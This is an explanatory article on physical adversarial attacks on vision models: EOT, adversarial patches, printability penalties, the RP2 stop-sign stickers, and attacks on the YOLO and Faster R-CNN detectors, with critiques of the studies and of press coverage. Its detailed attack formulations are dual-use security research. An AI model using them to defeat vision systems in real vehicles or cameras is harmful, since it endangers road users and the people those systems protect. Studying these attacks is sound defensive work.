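# Physical adversarial attacks on stop signs and pedestrian detectors, and how they compare with attacks on faces

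## How an attack on an image became an attack on an object

A physical adversarial attack changes a real object so that an image-recognition model gives a wrong output when a camera films the object. The change can be a poster over a stop sign, a few stickers, a printed board or the pattern on a shirt. A person still recognises a stop sign with odd colours or a man holding up a garish picture, but the model may output a different label or none. Researchers have studied such attacks since about 2016, largely on road signs, pedestrians and faces, because cars, surveillance cameras and access-control systems can rely on such models.

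The idea began with stored images. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a model gives a wrong output. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, framed the search for one as an optimisation problem. Take an image $x$, written as a list of $m$ pixel values between 0 and 1, a classifier $f$ (a model that gives one label to the whole image) and a wrong label $l$ that the attacker wants. The task is to find the smallest change $r$ that produces this label:

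$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l, \quad x+r\in[0,1]^m$$

An exact solution is hard to compute, so they turned the demand for the label into a penalty:

$$\min_r \; c\,\|r\| + \mathrm{loss}_f(x+r,\,l)$$

The loss falls as the model gives $l$ more probability, and the constant $c$ sets the weight given to the size of the change. Most later attacks on signs, clothes and glasses minimise an extended version of this expression.

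The search is practical because a neural network is differentiable. Backpropagation, the procedure that trains the network, gives the direction in which each number should move to lower the loss. In training, the numbers that move are the network's weights. An attacker freezes the weights and moves the pixels instead. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, cut the search to a single step:

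$$x_{adv} = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, y_{true})\big)$$

Here $J$ is the loss for the true label, and the attack changes every pixel by the same small amount $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises that loss. Any wrong label will do, so the attack is untargeted, unlike the targeted 2013 version, in which the attacker picks the label.

Both need the model's gradients, which an attacker can compute only with its structure and weights. Researchers call this white-box access, and they call attacks without it black-box. Szegedy and colleagues had found that classifiers with different structures or training data often misclassify the same adversarial example, a property called transfer. An attacker without white-box access can therefore compute a pattern on their own model, called the surrogate, and try it on the target, with no guarantee that it will work.

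### What a printer and a camera do to a small change

A change that works on a stored image can be far smaller than the errors a printer introduces. In *Accessorize to a Crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) altered stored photographs of faces before they attacked face recognition with printed eyeglass frames. An average change of 1.7 per pixel was enough for the stored photographs. When they printed such a pattern and scanned it back in, the average error was 22.9 per pixel, more than ten times as large. A camera then adds noise and blur, and differences in light and viewing angle change the image further.

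*Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) measured how much of an attack's effect survives printing and photography. They printed clean and adversarial images on an office printer, photographed them with a phone, cropped them automatically and gave them to Inception v3, a classifier for the thousand ImageNet categories. Each condition used 102 images. With the one-step method and $\epsilon = 16$ on the usual scale of 0 to 255, the effect survived: the classifier was right on 36.4% of the photographed adversarial images, against 79.8% of the photographed clean ones.

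How well an attack survived printing depended on the kind of change made to the image. Kurakin and colleagues measured this with a destruction rate, the share of working adversarial images that stop working after being printed and photographed. For the one-step method it was 12.5% at $\epsilon = 16$ and 61.1% at $\epsilon = 2$. Another method took many small steps towards the label with the lowest predicted probability. It was the strongest attack on stored images, leaving the classifier right only 1% of the time at $\epsilon = 16$, but the weakest on printed ones, with a destruction rate of 72.2%. Its finer adjustments depend on exact pixel values that the printer and camera do not preserve.

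The test was easy in some respects, because the phone pointed roughly straight at the page in ordinary indoor light and the "object" was still a picture. It was also hard, because nobody had prepared the images for printing. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) returned to the same set-up and confirmed that printing wipes out plain attacks with $\epsilon$ between 2 and 16. When the optimisation accounted for distortion from the printer and camera, changes of that size worked again, in many cases reducing the classifier's accuracy to zero, so their small size alone does not explain why the plain attacks failed.

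### Optimising for many views at once

A flat sheet seen from the front is an easy case. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, wanted an object that a classifier would mislabel from any side. Their method, expectation over transformation (EOT), replaces the single image in the basic problem with an average over random changes of view:

$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\log P(l \mid t(x'))\big] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[d(t(x'),t(x))\big]$$

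$T$ is a collection of transformations that the attacker chooses, such as rotations and changes in size or brightness, and $t$ is one random draw from it. The first term rewards a pattern $x'$ that gets the target label $l$ on average after transformation. The second, with weight $\lambda$, keeps the transformed result close in colour to the transformed original. At each step, the computer draws a batch of transformations, averages the gradients and adjusts the pattern slightly. For solid objects, $t$ wraps the pattern around a digital model of the object and renders it from a random pose. Each batch held 40 such views.

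They then 3D-printed a turtle designed to be labelled "rifle" and a baseball designed to be labelled "espresso". In 100 photographs of each, Inception v3 labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 and a turtle in 2, and the baseball espresso in 59 and a baseball in 10. Many of the other errors were close to the target. For example, the turtle's next most common label was "revolver". The test used only two objects and one classifier, and the viewpoints came from someone walking around with a camera, but the classifier labelled unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time.

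With EOT, a wider range of transformations requires a larger change, and the attack isn't guaranteed to work for views outside that range. The simulated camera distance for the turtle ran only from 2.5 to 3.0 units, while a car approaching a sign covers a much wider range. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, whose stickers made a classifier misread a stop sign, objected in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017) that simulated transformations can miss physical effects. They added real photographs of signs taken at different distances and angles. Athalye and colleagues replied that collecting such photographs takes a lot of resources and is infeasible for many objects. It seems practical for something as standard as a road sign.

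Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, dropped the requirement that the change be small. They let a printed patch look like anything at all, and asked only that it work on any background:

$$\hat p = \arg\max_p \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim X,\,t\sim T,\,\ell\sim L}\big[\log \Pr(l \mid A(p,x,\ell,t))\big]$$

The operator $A$ pastes the patch $p$ into image $x$ at place $\ell$ after transformation $t$, and the average now runs over images and places as well as views. In a demonstration, the classifier VGG16 labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. With the patch beside the banana as a small round sticker, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence. A plain photograph of a toaster, pasted in at the same size, was much less effective than the patch.

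Brown and colleagues also tested transfer by computing one patch on four ImageNet models and trying it on a fifth. It worked in digital images, but it had to be fairly large to work reliably. The printed sticker had some effect on another company's phone app, but only when it filled much of the picture. They suggested that the effect may have been limited because they had not restricted the patch to printable colours.

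### Penalties for colours and edges that will not print

The non-printability score (NPS) deals with colour. Sharif and colleagues introduced it for their eyeglass frames. Let $P$ be a set of colours that the printer can reproduce, each a triple of red, green and blue values between 0 and 1. The score of one pixel's colour $\hat p$ is the product of its distances to all of them, and the score of a pattern is the sum over its pixels:

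$$\mathrm{NPS}(\hat p) = \prod_{p\in P} |\hat p - p|$$

Other papers use the distance to the nearest printable colour. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, who hid people from a detector with a printed board, write it this way:

$$L_{nps} = \sum_{\hat p} \min_{p\in P} |\hat p - p|$$

*Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision*, a 2022 survey, gives a squared version of the second form and credits it to Sharif and colleagues, but their paper uses the product.

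The two forms can behave differently. Suppose a printer can make only black (0, 0, 0), white (1, 1, 1) and a dull red (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), and a pixel in the pattern is pure red (1, 0, 0). Its distances to the three colours are 1, 1.414 and 0.245, so the product is 0.346 and the nearest distance is 0.245. If the printer can also make a dark blue (0, 0, 0.6), at a distance of 1.166, the product rises to 0.404, even though the pixel is no easier or harder to print and the nearest distance is still 0.245. A long palette can also make the product very small: thirty colours at a distance of 0.7 each give about 0.00002. Both forms are zero for a colour that the printer can match exactly, so either can serve as a penalty. But their values are not comparable between papers, and a weight that suits one form will not suit the other.

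The choice of palette also matters. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) write that most published scores rely on a generic list of colours instead of measurements from the printer in use. They include the original score in this criticism, which seems unfair because Sharif and colleagues printed a palette, photographed it and reduced the result to 30 colours. Shrestha and colleagues printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours, then computed decals for vehicle roofs as filmed from the air. Compared with decals limited to an even grid of digital colours, decals limited to the measured colours were more effective against three of six models that label an image pixel by pixel, and less effective against two of four detectors. A printer's limits therefore need not weaken a pattern. When they printed decals and filmed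 them, they found no effect, though the test was too weak to rule out the 12% success rate of their simulation.

Total variation, the other penalty, deals with abrupt changes of colour. For a pattern $r$ with pixels $r_{i,j}$ it is

$$TV(r) = \sum_{i,j}\sqrt{(r_{i,j}-r_{i+1,j})^2 + (r_{i,j}-r_{i,j+1})^2}$$

A patch of one flat colour scores zero. A fine black-and-white chequerboard scores about 1.41 per pixel, the maximum for a greyscale pattern. Sharif and colleagues argued for keeping the total score low because cameras are unlikely to capture extreme differences between neighbouring pixels, and because smooth patches look more natural to bystanders.

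A typical later attack minimises the loss averaged by EOT plus weighted penalties for non-printability and total variation. *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (2025) still trains its patches with both penalties.

### From one label to many boxes

The turtle and the toaster sticker fooled classifiers, which give each image one label on the assumption that it shows one thing. Brown and colleagues thought their patch exploited this assumption by being more conspicuous to the model than anything else in the image. A detector finds the objects in a scene and gives each one a box, a label and a confidence score, so they expected it to label the toaster patch as a toaster and still detect the other objects. To hide a stop sign from a detector, an attacker has to suppress the detection of that sign, wherever it appears in the frame and whatever its size.

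Detectors come in two main designs. YOLO v2, which Redmon and Farhadi (2016), in *YOLO9000*, introduced, is a one-stage detector: a single network goes over the image once and outputs every box together. It divides the image into a grid, 13 by 13 cells for an input of 416 by 416 pixels, and predicts five boxes per cell. Each box starts from a typical shape, of width $p_w$ and height $p_h$, which the network then adjusts:

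$$b_x = \sigma(t_x) + c_x, \qquad b_w = p_w e^{t_w}, \qquad \text{objectness} = \sigma(t_o)$$

The $t$ values are the network's raw outputs, $c_x$ is the position of the cell, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, which keeps the centre of the box inside its cell. The vertical position and the height work the same way. The objectness score is the detector's confidence that the box contains any object, and in training it also reflects how well the box fits. Separate class scores give the probability of each label, assuming the box contains an object.

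In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) describe the remaining steps for a version with 19 by 19 cells and 80 classes, which makes 1,805 boxes per image. The detector multiplies each box's objectness by its highest class score and discards the box if the product is below a threshold, which they give as 0.1. If a box has an objectness of 0.8 and a stop-sign score of 0.9, the product is 0.72 and the detector keeps it. If a pattern lowers the objectness to 0.1, the product is 0.09 and the detector discards the box, even with the same class score. Lowering the class score instead can have the same result. Non-maximum suppression then removes boxes that largely overlap a more confident one, so that each object keeps a single box. Since one remaining box is enough for a detection, a pattern meant to hide an object has to bring all of the object's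 boxes below the threshold.

Faster R-CNN (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) detects objects in two stages. First, a region proposal network slides a small window over a map of image features. At each position, it gives each of nine reference boxes, in three sizes and three proportions, a correction to its coordinates and an objectness score, which estimates whether the box contains an object. About 2,400 positions produce more than 20,000 candidates. A second network then labels the best of these, typically 300, and refines their boxes. *A Study on Real-time Object Detection using Deep Learning* (2026) still describes the design as a leading choice where accuracy matters most.

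The second stage makes the attack harder. *ShapeShifter* (Chen, Cornelius and colleagues, 2018) points out that several proposals of different sizes and proportions can cover the same object, and that the pattern has to mislead the labelling in all of them. Faster R-CNN also works differently from YOLO v2, so trying a pattern computed on YOLO v2 against Faster R-CNN is a common way to test whether an attack transfers between detectors.

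An attack that hides a stop sign or a pedestrian is meant to make the model miss or mislabel a member of a category, regardless of which stop sign or person it is. An attack on an individual has to change the identity a face recogniser assigns to a particular person, while the face still clearly looks like a face.

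## Stickers that made a classifier read a stop sign as a speed limit

A stop sign is a red octagon with four white letters, so an odd pattern stands out on it more than in a busy photograph, and a car films it from far away as well as from a few feet. Lu and colleagues had earlier altered images of road signs too slightly for a person to notice, printed them on A4 paper and concluded that adversarial examples do not work in the physical world. Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models*, reached the opposite conclusion, mainly by giving up on tiny changes. Most of their patterns were plainly visible, but they wanted each one to cover only the sign and to look to a passer-by like fading, graffiti or vandalism.

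They named the method Robust Physical Perturbations, or RP2. The paper went online in the summer of 2017 with its authors listed alphabetically. Eykholt and colleagues published the final version at a computer-vision conference in 2018 under a slightly different title.

### What RP2 minimises

RP2 searches for a change $\delta$ to the sign. In the final version the problem is

$$\arg\min_\delta \; \lambda\|M_x\cdot\delta\|_p + \mathrm{NPS} + \mathbb{E}_{x_i\sim X^V}\, J\big(f_\theta(x_i + T_i(M_x\cdot\delta)),\, y^*\big)$$

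$M_x$ is the mask, a grid of zeros and ones the same size as the classifier's input. Multiplying $\delta$ by the mask erases the change wherever the mask is zero. This keeps the pattern off the background, since an attacker can put stickers on a sign but not on the sky behind it. The mask also sets the pattern's shape, which might be the whole octagon, the letters of a word or a few rectangles.

The last term makes the classifier $f_\theta$ give the wrong label. $J$ is the loss for the target label $y^*$, which was "Speed Limit 45" in most of the experiments. The loss is averaged over $X^V$, a collection of pictures of the sign, as in expectation over transformation, except that $X^V$ includes real photographs as well as synthetic variations. For the poster attacks, the researchers took 34 photographs, none of them in the classifier's training data.

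The alignment function $T_i$ rotates or squeezes the pattern to match the sign's appearance in picture $x_i$, because a sticker on the real sign would appear rotated or squeezed in the same way. The 2017 version had no such function and added the same masked pattern to every cropped photograph. Yet its headline rates, 100% in the lab and 84.8% from a moving car, are the same as those in the final version. The alignment function may therefore have contributed less to these results than its place in the formula suggests.

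The other two terms limit the pattern. The first penalises the size of the change, and raising its weight $\lambda$ makes the pattern fainter. The second, NPS, is the product form of Sharif and colleagues' non-printability score.

### Finding where the sign is weak

Evtimov and colleagues first shaped the stickers as the words "LOVE" and "HATE", which resemble ordinary graffiti, but they worked in only two thirds of the lab photographs. The researchers suspected that the letters covered parts of the sign that had little influence on the label, so they ran the optimisation in two passes to find the parts that had more.

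In the first pass, the mask covers the whole octagon, and the size penalty is the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes. The second pass uses a mask placed over the weak regions and the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squares. For example, changing one pixel by 1 and changing ten pixels by 0.1 each give the same L1 norm of 1, but the L2 norm is 1 for the single pixel and only 0.32 for the ten. L2 therefore favors spreading a change thinly. L1 penalizes both changes equally, so the change tends to gather on the pixels where it lowers the loss most.

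For the stop sign, the change was concentrated in several fairly small regions. The researchers put rectangular masks over them, partly because rectangles would pass for abstract art, and the optimisation filled two with solid black and two with solid white. They thought it chose these extremes because such a small area needed the largest possible change in each pixel.

The classifier's low resolution probably also makes coarse shapes more effective. The classifier shrinks every cropped sign to 32 by 32 pixels, about one pixel per inch for a sign 30 inches wide, so detail much finer than an inch is lost before the network receives the image.

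The researchers adjusted the algorithm's stickers by hand. White stickers on ordinary paper came out darker than white in photographs, so they switched to photo paper. Shrinking the photographs also blended the edges of the stickers with the colours around them, so they made all the stickers larger than the computed pattern. They credit these adjustments with their reported success rates, which therefore reflect some trial and error as well as the optimised pattern.

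### Two classifiers, fifteen views and a car park

The researchers knew of no public classifier for American road signs, so they trained a small network, LISA-CNN, on the LISA dataset of American signs. They kept 17 common sign types out of the dataset's 47, with at most 500 training images per type and 4,083 in all. LISA-CNN reached 91% accuracy on test images. The second classifier, GTSRB-CNN, was trained on a modified version of a German benchmark and reached 95.7% accuracy. Both classifiers take an image already cropped to one sign.

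For the lab test, they photographed each altered sign with a phone from 15 combinations of distance and angle. Five were at 5 feet, with angles from 0 to 60 degrees, and three at 10 feet. There were two each at 15 and 20 feet, and one each, head-on, at 25, 30 and 40 feet. They photographed an unaltered sign from the same places and computed the success rate as

$$\frac{\sum_{c\in C}\mathbb{1}\big[f_\theta(A(c))=y^* \text{ and } f_\theta(c)=y\big]}{\sum_{c\in C}\mathbb{1}\big[f_\theta(c)=y\big]}$$

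Here $c$ is a photograph of the clean sign, $A(c)$ is a photograph of the altered sign taken from the same place, and $y$ is the correct label. A view counts only if the classifier labels the clean sign correctly, so that its ordinary mistakes are not counted as successful attacks.

Evtimov and colleagues put the minimum stopping distance at about 45 feet for a car travelling at 30 mph. Every lab view is closer than that, so the drive-by test matters more for road safety than the larger number of lab experiments would suggest. The researchers ran this test in a mostly empty car park, with a team member holding the sign. They started filming about 250 feet away, drove towards the sign at up to 20 mph and gave every tenth frame to the classifier. In two runs past a clean stop sign, LISA-CNN labelled every sampled frame correctly.

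### The results, and one row of them in detail

| Pattern | Classifier | Target label | Lab photographs | Drive-by frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poster over a stop sign | LISA-CNN | Speed Limit 45 | 15 of 15 (100%) | 37 of 37 (100%) |
| Graffiti-like stickers | LISA-CNN | Speed Limit 45 | 10 of 15 (66.67%) | – |
| Abstract stickers | LISA-CNN | Speed Limit 45 | 15 of 15 (100%) | 28 of 33 (84.8%) |
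| Abstract stickers | GTSRB-CNN | Speed Limit 80 | 12 of 15 (80%) | 28 of 32 (87.5%) |
| Poster over a right-turn sign | LISA-CNN | Stop | 11 of 15 (73.33%) | – |

LISA-CNN labelled 15 photographs of a stop sign with graffiti stickers as "Speed Limit 45" ten times, "Stop" four times and "Yield" once. The targeted success rate is therefore 66.67% (10/15), and the rate for any wrong label is 73.33% (11/15). The stickers were less effective at close range, producing the "Speed Limit 45" label in all seven photographs taken from 15 feet or farther, two of three at 10 feet, and one of five at 5 feet.

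The single success at 5 feet, from an angle of 30 degrees, had a confidence of just 0.25. The next label, "Signal Ahead", had 0.18, and the other 15 labels shared the rest. This view counts as one success, as does the view from 20 feet in which "Speed Limit 45" had a confidence of 0.70. If a system ignored every label with a confidence below 0.5, the ten successes would fall to eight, but the system would still not recognise the stop sign in any of the 15 views. The confidence in "Stop" never rose above 0.40, compared with an average of 0.968 on the clean sign, so the stickers weakened the correct label even in the views where they failed to replace it.

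In the lab, the abstract stickers made LISA-CNN read the stop sign as a speed limit in all 15 photographs, with an average confidence of 62.4%, but some of the margins were thin. At 5 feet and 45 degrees, "Speed Limit 45" scored 0.37 and "Stop" scored 0.31. The poster, which could alter the whole face of the sign, averaged 80.5%. Fifteen photographs are also a small sample, and they were not drawn at random from all possible views. Even if they had been, 15 successes out of 15 would be compatible with a true success rate as low as about 82%, at the 95% confidence level.

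GTSRB-CNN gave the wrong label with much more confidence, at least 0.95 in every view from 20 feet or more, but the attack failed at some unexpected positions. At 15 feet and 15 degrees, the classifier correctly classified the sign as "Stop" with a confidence of 0.90. It classified the sign as "Speed Limit 80" with a confidence of 0.98 when the view was straight on from the same distance, and 0.97 when the view was from 20 feet at the same 15-degree angle. The pattern's effect does not fade smoothly as distance and angle increase, and a modest change of position can undo it.

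In the drive-by tests, the abstract stickers failed mostly when the camera was within about 5 feet of the sign. Evtimov and colleagues argue that this does not make the attack less serious, since a car that close has no time to react, which seems right. Each percentage comes from only two video recordings, and neighbouring frames of one approach look much alike. A rate of 84.8% therefore means that the wrong label held through most of two approaches. Nobody measured how many drives out of 100 the attack would succeed on.

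The method could also produce labels other than a speed limit. On a right-turn sign, the researchers changed only the arrow, which came out looking faded, and aimed for "Stop". In the four photographs where the attack missed this target, the classifier still chose a wrong label. Its confidence was low throughout, however, and in one of the successes "Stop" and "Yield" both scored 0.13 after rounding.

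### What the attacker had to know and control

RP2 needs white-box access. Evtimov and colleagues left open whether a physical pattern computed on a surrogate would transfer to another classifier.

The researchers also cropped each photograph by hand, so that the sign filled the frame much as it had when they computed the pattern. When Eykholt and colleagues used random crops instead, the targeted success rate of the abstract stickers fell from 100% in the lab to 70% on LISA-CNN, and from 80% to 60% on GTSRB-CNN. The lower rates are probably the better guide to how the stickers would affect a classifier in a car, where software has to find the sign first and its crops will not match the attacker's. Critics also objected that a car needs a detector and not just a classifier. The same group soon extended RP2 to detectors, as Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues (2017) reported in *Physical adversarial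 examples against deep neural networks*.

Nobody tested the claim that the patterns are inconspicuous. The researchers assumed that casual observers would dismiss the stickers as vandalism, because real signs often have graffiti, and they suggested user studies to check this. They also left more thorough tests of lighting and partly hidden signs to later work.

### How the news turned a classifier into a car

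The vehicle in the drive-by test carried a camera, and the researchers ran the video frames through their own classifier. No self-driving car took part in the study, but much of the coverage in 2017 got this wrong. SC Media's *Subtle manipulation of street signs can fool self-driving cars, researchers report* said the researchers had "tricked self-driving cars" in 100% of test cases. Car Throttle's *Self-Driving Cars Could Be Fooled Into Dangerous Manoeuvres* went furthest, reporting that they had hacked into an unnamed manufacturer's driving software and run the tests on it, though there was no such manufacturer.

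Other reports described the experiment roughly correctly but added consequences that it could not show. Engadget's *You can confuse self-driving cars by altering street signs* (2017) correctly attributed the error to a computer vision algorithm, but opened with autonomous cars crashing into each other. Global News, in *Here's how scientists convinced self-driving cars that stop signs were speed limit signs*, raised the possibility that a car might speed up to 45 mph before stopping. The study tested only how the classifier labeled the sign. What a car does next depends on the rest of its software. Autoblog (2017) reported comments from Tarek El-Gaaly of the self-driving start-up Voyage, who pointed out that a car could check a sign against its location and use several cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. A car with these safeguards could still fail, but the experiment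 did not test this.

Press coverage also confused how much skill the attack required. TechRadar's *Driverless cars can be tricked with simple stickers on road signs* suggested that it would not take much to cripple a whole road network. The stickers are easy to print, but computing them required the classifier's weights. Even IEEE Spectrum's *Slight Street Sign Modifications Can Completely Fool Machine Learning Algorithms* (2017), one of the more careful accounts, got this partly wrong. It made clear that the researchers had trained their own classifier on a few thousand signs, but it described white-box access as the ability to feed in images and see the outputs, which is black-box access. The difference matters because a car's owner might have black-box access without having the weights, and the study did not test whether that would be enough for the attack.

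The researchers are partly responsible for the confusion between fooling their classifier and fooling a car. They chose road signs because of their importance for safety, and their paper warned of "severe consequences for autonomous driving systems". In December 2017 their own institution was still confusing the two. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Machine Learning Modules* (2017), from the University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab, described an experiment on whether an altered sign could mislead "the computer of an autonomous vehicle", and explained only further down that the photographs went to the researchers' own classifier.

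The researchers wrote in a published list of questions and answers that their attack "would most likely not work as-is" on existing self-driving cars. Morris (2017) quoted this in Fortune, in *Researchers Show How Simple Stickers Could Trick Self-Driving Cars*. Evidence from cars on sale came later, including the tests that UC Irvine (2025) announced.

In a comment on the security writer Bruce Schneier's blog post *Confusing Self-Driving Cars by Altering Road Signs* (Schneier, 2017), Sean Colbath proposed a more accurate headline: "Researchers find a way to fool a classifier that they themselves built". He added that speed limits made up about a quarter of the training data, so a confused classifier would tend to output one of them. That figure is about right for all the speed-limit signs together, but "Speed Limit 45" accounted for only 114 of the 4,083 training images, under 3%, and LISA-CNN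 never gave that label to the clean stop sign. A general bias towards speed limits can hardly explain 15 hits out of 15 on one chosen label. Colbath's headline is still fair, because the study showed that a few stickers could control the output of a small classifier whose weights the attackers had, but not whether they would do the same to the software in a car.

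## Stop signs that object detectors missed or mislabelled

The RP2 experiments used photographs cropped by hand, so the classifier never had to find a stop sign in a whole street scene. A few months later, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017) tested the same altered signs on two ready-made detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, and both still detected the signs.

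Lu and colleagues first tested Faster R-CNN and YOLO on the photographs in the RP2 paper, and both detectors recognised every altered sign. They then tested the drive-by videos, first using the copies on the project's website and later the full-resolution originals, which the RP2 team sent them. Both detectors recognised the posters and the stickered signs about as well as real ones. Faster R-CNN did better than YOLO, which stopped detecting the sign sooner as it shrank in the frame. Lu and colleagues published no counts, because they thought the effect too strong to need a significance test. Their results show that the signs did not disappear, but not whether the stickers lowered detection a little.

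### Why a detector might be harder to fool

Lu and colleagues suspected that RP2 seemed to work from many distances and angles because cropping and resizing the sign had already removed most of the difference between the views. A sign cropped out and resized to 32 by 32 pixels gives the classifier nearly the same picture whether the camera was 10 feet away or 40. Resizing also undoes much of the squeeze that a slanted view produces.

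A picture that small also leaves the attacker fewer pixels to change. Lu and colleagues contrasted it with YOLO, where they said each cell of a 7 by 7 grid covers 64 by 64 pixels. Those numbers fit the first version of YOLO, but they cite YOLO v2, where a cell covers 32 by 32 pixels. The contrast is therefore weaker than they made it, although each YOLO prediction also uses features from well outside its cell.

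Detectors also place their boxes imprecisely. The usual measure is intersection over union, the area shared by the predicted and true boxes divided by the total area they cover. Suppose a sign is 90 pixels wide, and the detector's box is the right size but 30 pixels too far to the right. The two boxes share a strip 60 pixels wide and together cover 120 pixels, so the score is 0.5, which a common test accepts as correct. A pattern on the sign would have to work wherever it fell inside such a box. RP2 succeeded less often in tests with random crops, which fits this argument.

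The remaining reason was context. A loose box includes some background, and YOLO uses features from much of the image, so a road or a pole may help it to recognise the sign. An earlier experiment in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017) gave some evidence for this. YOLO found the stop sign in 30% of 100 unaltered photographs taken from the passenger window of a car, but in only 11% after the researchers cropped away the background. Cropping also changes the sign's size in the frame, so the drop does not measure context alone.

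Their worry about distance came from the same experiment. They computed patterns on YOLO, printed the signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. With a pattern built up in many small steps, YOLO found 29% of the altered signs from the shorter distance, compared with 65% of the clean ones. From 1.5 metres the rates were 27% and 28%, so the attack had practically stopped working. But a coarser pattern, computed on a road-sign classifier, did better from farther away. At 1.5 metres, YOLO found 7% of those signs and 30% of the clean ones. That test used only 30 signs, but it suggested that distance mainly destroys fine detail.

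Lu and colleagues also found RP2's result odd on theoretical grounds. A classifier gets most test images right, so adversarial examples must be rare among images. If a pattern kept working as the distance and two viewing angles varied, a single sign would produce a continuous family of errors, and they thought the cropping was a simpler explanation. Athalye and colleagues' turtle is a partial counterexample, since its label stayed wrong as the camera moved around it, though at a nearly fixed distance.

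Lu and colleagues claimed only that nobody had yet produced evidence of a physical object that fooled a detector, and wrote that they did not consider detectors "necessarily immune". They thought it more likely that someone would find a pattern that worked occasionally, from the right viewpoint. *DPatch* (2018), which presented another attack, soon supported their distinction between classifiers and detectors. It reported that Brown and colleagues' toaster patch did not fool Faster R-CNN, and gave the same explanation, that a detector locates objects before it labels them.

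### The critics make a sign of their own

By December 2017, three of the four critics had produced some of the missing evidence. Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, filmed 22 approaches to stop signs and used five frames from each of 12 videos to compute a pattern on Faster R-CNN. They minimised

$$\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N}\;\max_{b\in B_k(T)} s(b)$$

$T$ is a flat picture of the sign's face, which the method pastes into each of the $N$ frames with the right slant, size and brightness. $B_k(T)$ is the set of boxes that the detector labels as stop signs in frame $k$, and $s(b)$ is the stop-sign score of box $b$. The formula averages the highest score in each frame over all the frames. The optimisation then changed the value of every pixel by the smallest step a digital image can store, hundreds or thousands of times.

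In stored video the patterns worked well. The researchers then printed three of them, stuck each on a real 30-inch sign and filmed it, with an unaltered 20-inch sign nearby. Faster R-CNN found the signs in these shares of the frames:

| Printed pattern | Altered sign found | Clean sign found |
|---|---|---|
| First | 121 of 185 (65%) | 109 of 187 (58%) |
| Second | 86 of 201 (43%) | 77 of 159 (48%) |
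| Third, by far the most extreme | 78 of 209 (37%) | 151 of 205 (74%) |

Only the third pattern clearly hid the sign. Faster R-CNN detected the first altered sign more often than the clean one, although the altered sign's larger size probably helped.

Such results need to be compared with how often the detector missed a clean sign. With a brighter print of the third pattern in front of the sky, the detector missed the altered sign in all 41 frames from far and medium distances, but it also missed the clean sign in 35 of 37, so these frames are weak evidence that the attack worked. The evidence was better in front of trees, where the detector found the altered sign in 13 of 77 frames and the clean one in 71 of 77. However, the researchers conceded that a dark pattern might have had too little contrast against dark leaves, and Chen and colleagues later objected that a person would have trouble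 seeing it too.

When Lu and colleagues confined the change to small regions, as stickers would, it fooled the detector only occasionally and only from far away. They concluded that predicting the bounding box acts as a natural defence, because every pattern that worked had to change the sign drastically.

### RP2 for a detector

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, who also developed RP2, answered the objection the same month in a short report, *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (2017). The report included video of a stickered stop sign that YOLO v2 mostly missed, but it gave no success rates and did not fully describe the method. In a post about the same work, Evtimov and colleagues wrote that YOLO and Faster R-CNN detected the sign only once the camera was about 3 or 4 feet away.

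Eykholt and colleagues published the method and the counts in 2018. Because any of YOLO v2's boxes can report the sign, they replaced RP2's loss with the highest stop-sign probability in any box:

$$J_d(x,y)=\max_{s\in S^2,\;b\in B} P\big(s,b,y,f_\theta(x)\big)$$

$P$ is the probability of class $y$, here a stop sign, in box $b$ of grid cell $s$, taken from the detector's output $f_\theta(x)$. If three boxes have stop-sign probabilities of 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1, the loss is the highest, 0.7, and the optimisation targets only that box. Once that probability drops below 0.4, the optimisation targets the second box instead. Lu, Sibai and Fabry had minimised almost the same quantity on Faster R-CNN.

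The first patterns failed when the sign moved to another part of the image. Eykholt and colleagues suspected that the detector was using the surroundings, so they placed and rotated the sign at random in each round of the optimisation. They also replaced the penalty on the size of the change, which had produced speckled patterns that lost their effect at a distance. Penalising total variation instead made the patterns smoother, and these worked from farther away.

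The researchers covered a stop sign with a full-size poster, or stuck two printed rectangles on it, one above the word "STOP" and one below. They began filming 30 feet away and stopped once the sign was out of view. They counted the attack as successful in a frame if the detector reported no stop sign in it.

| Detector | Place | Poster | Stickers |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | Indoors | 202 of 236 (85.6%) | 210 of 247 (85.0%) |
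| YOLO v2 | Outdoors | 156 of 215 (72.5%) | 146 of 230 (63.5%) |
| Faster R-CNN | Indoors | 189 of 220 (85.9%) | 146 of 248 (58.9%) |
| Faster R-CNN | Outdoors | 84 of 209 (40.2%) | 47 of 249 (18.9%) |

The YOLO v2 results are for white-box attacks, and the Faster R-CNN results measure how well those attacks transfer to another detector. The stickers worked least well when part of the sign was out of frame, because the stickers could be out of frame too, whereas some of the poster's pattern always stayed in view.

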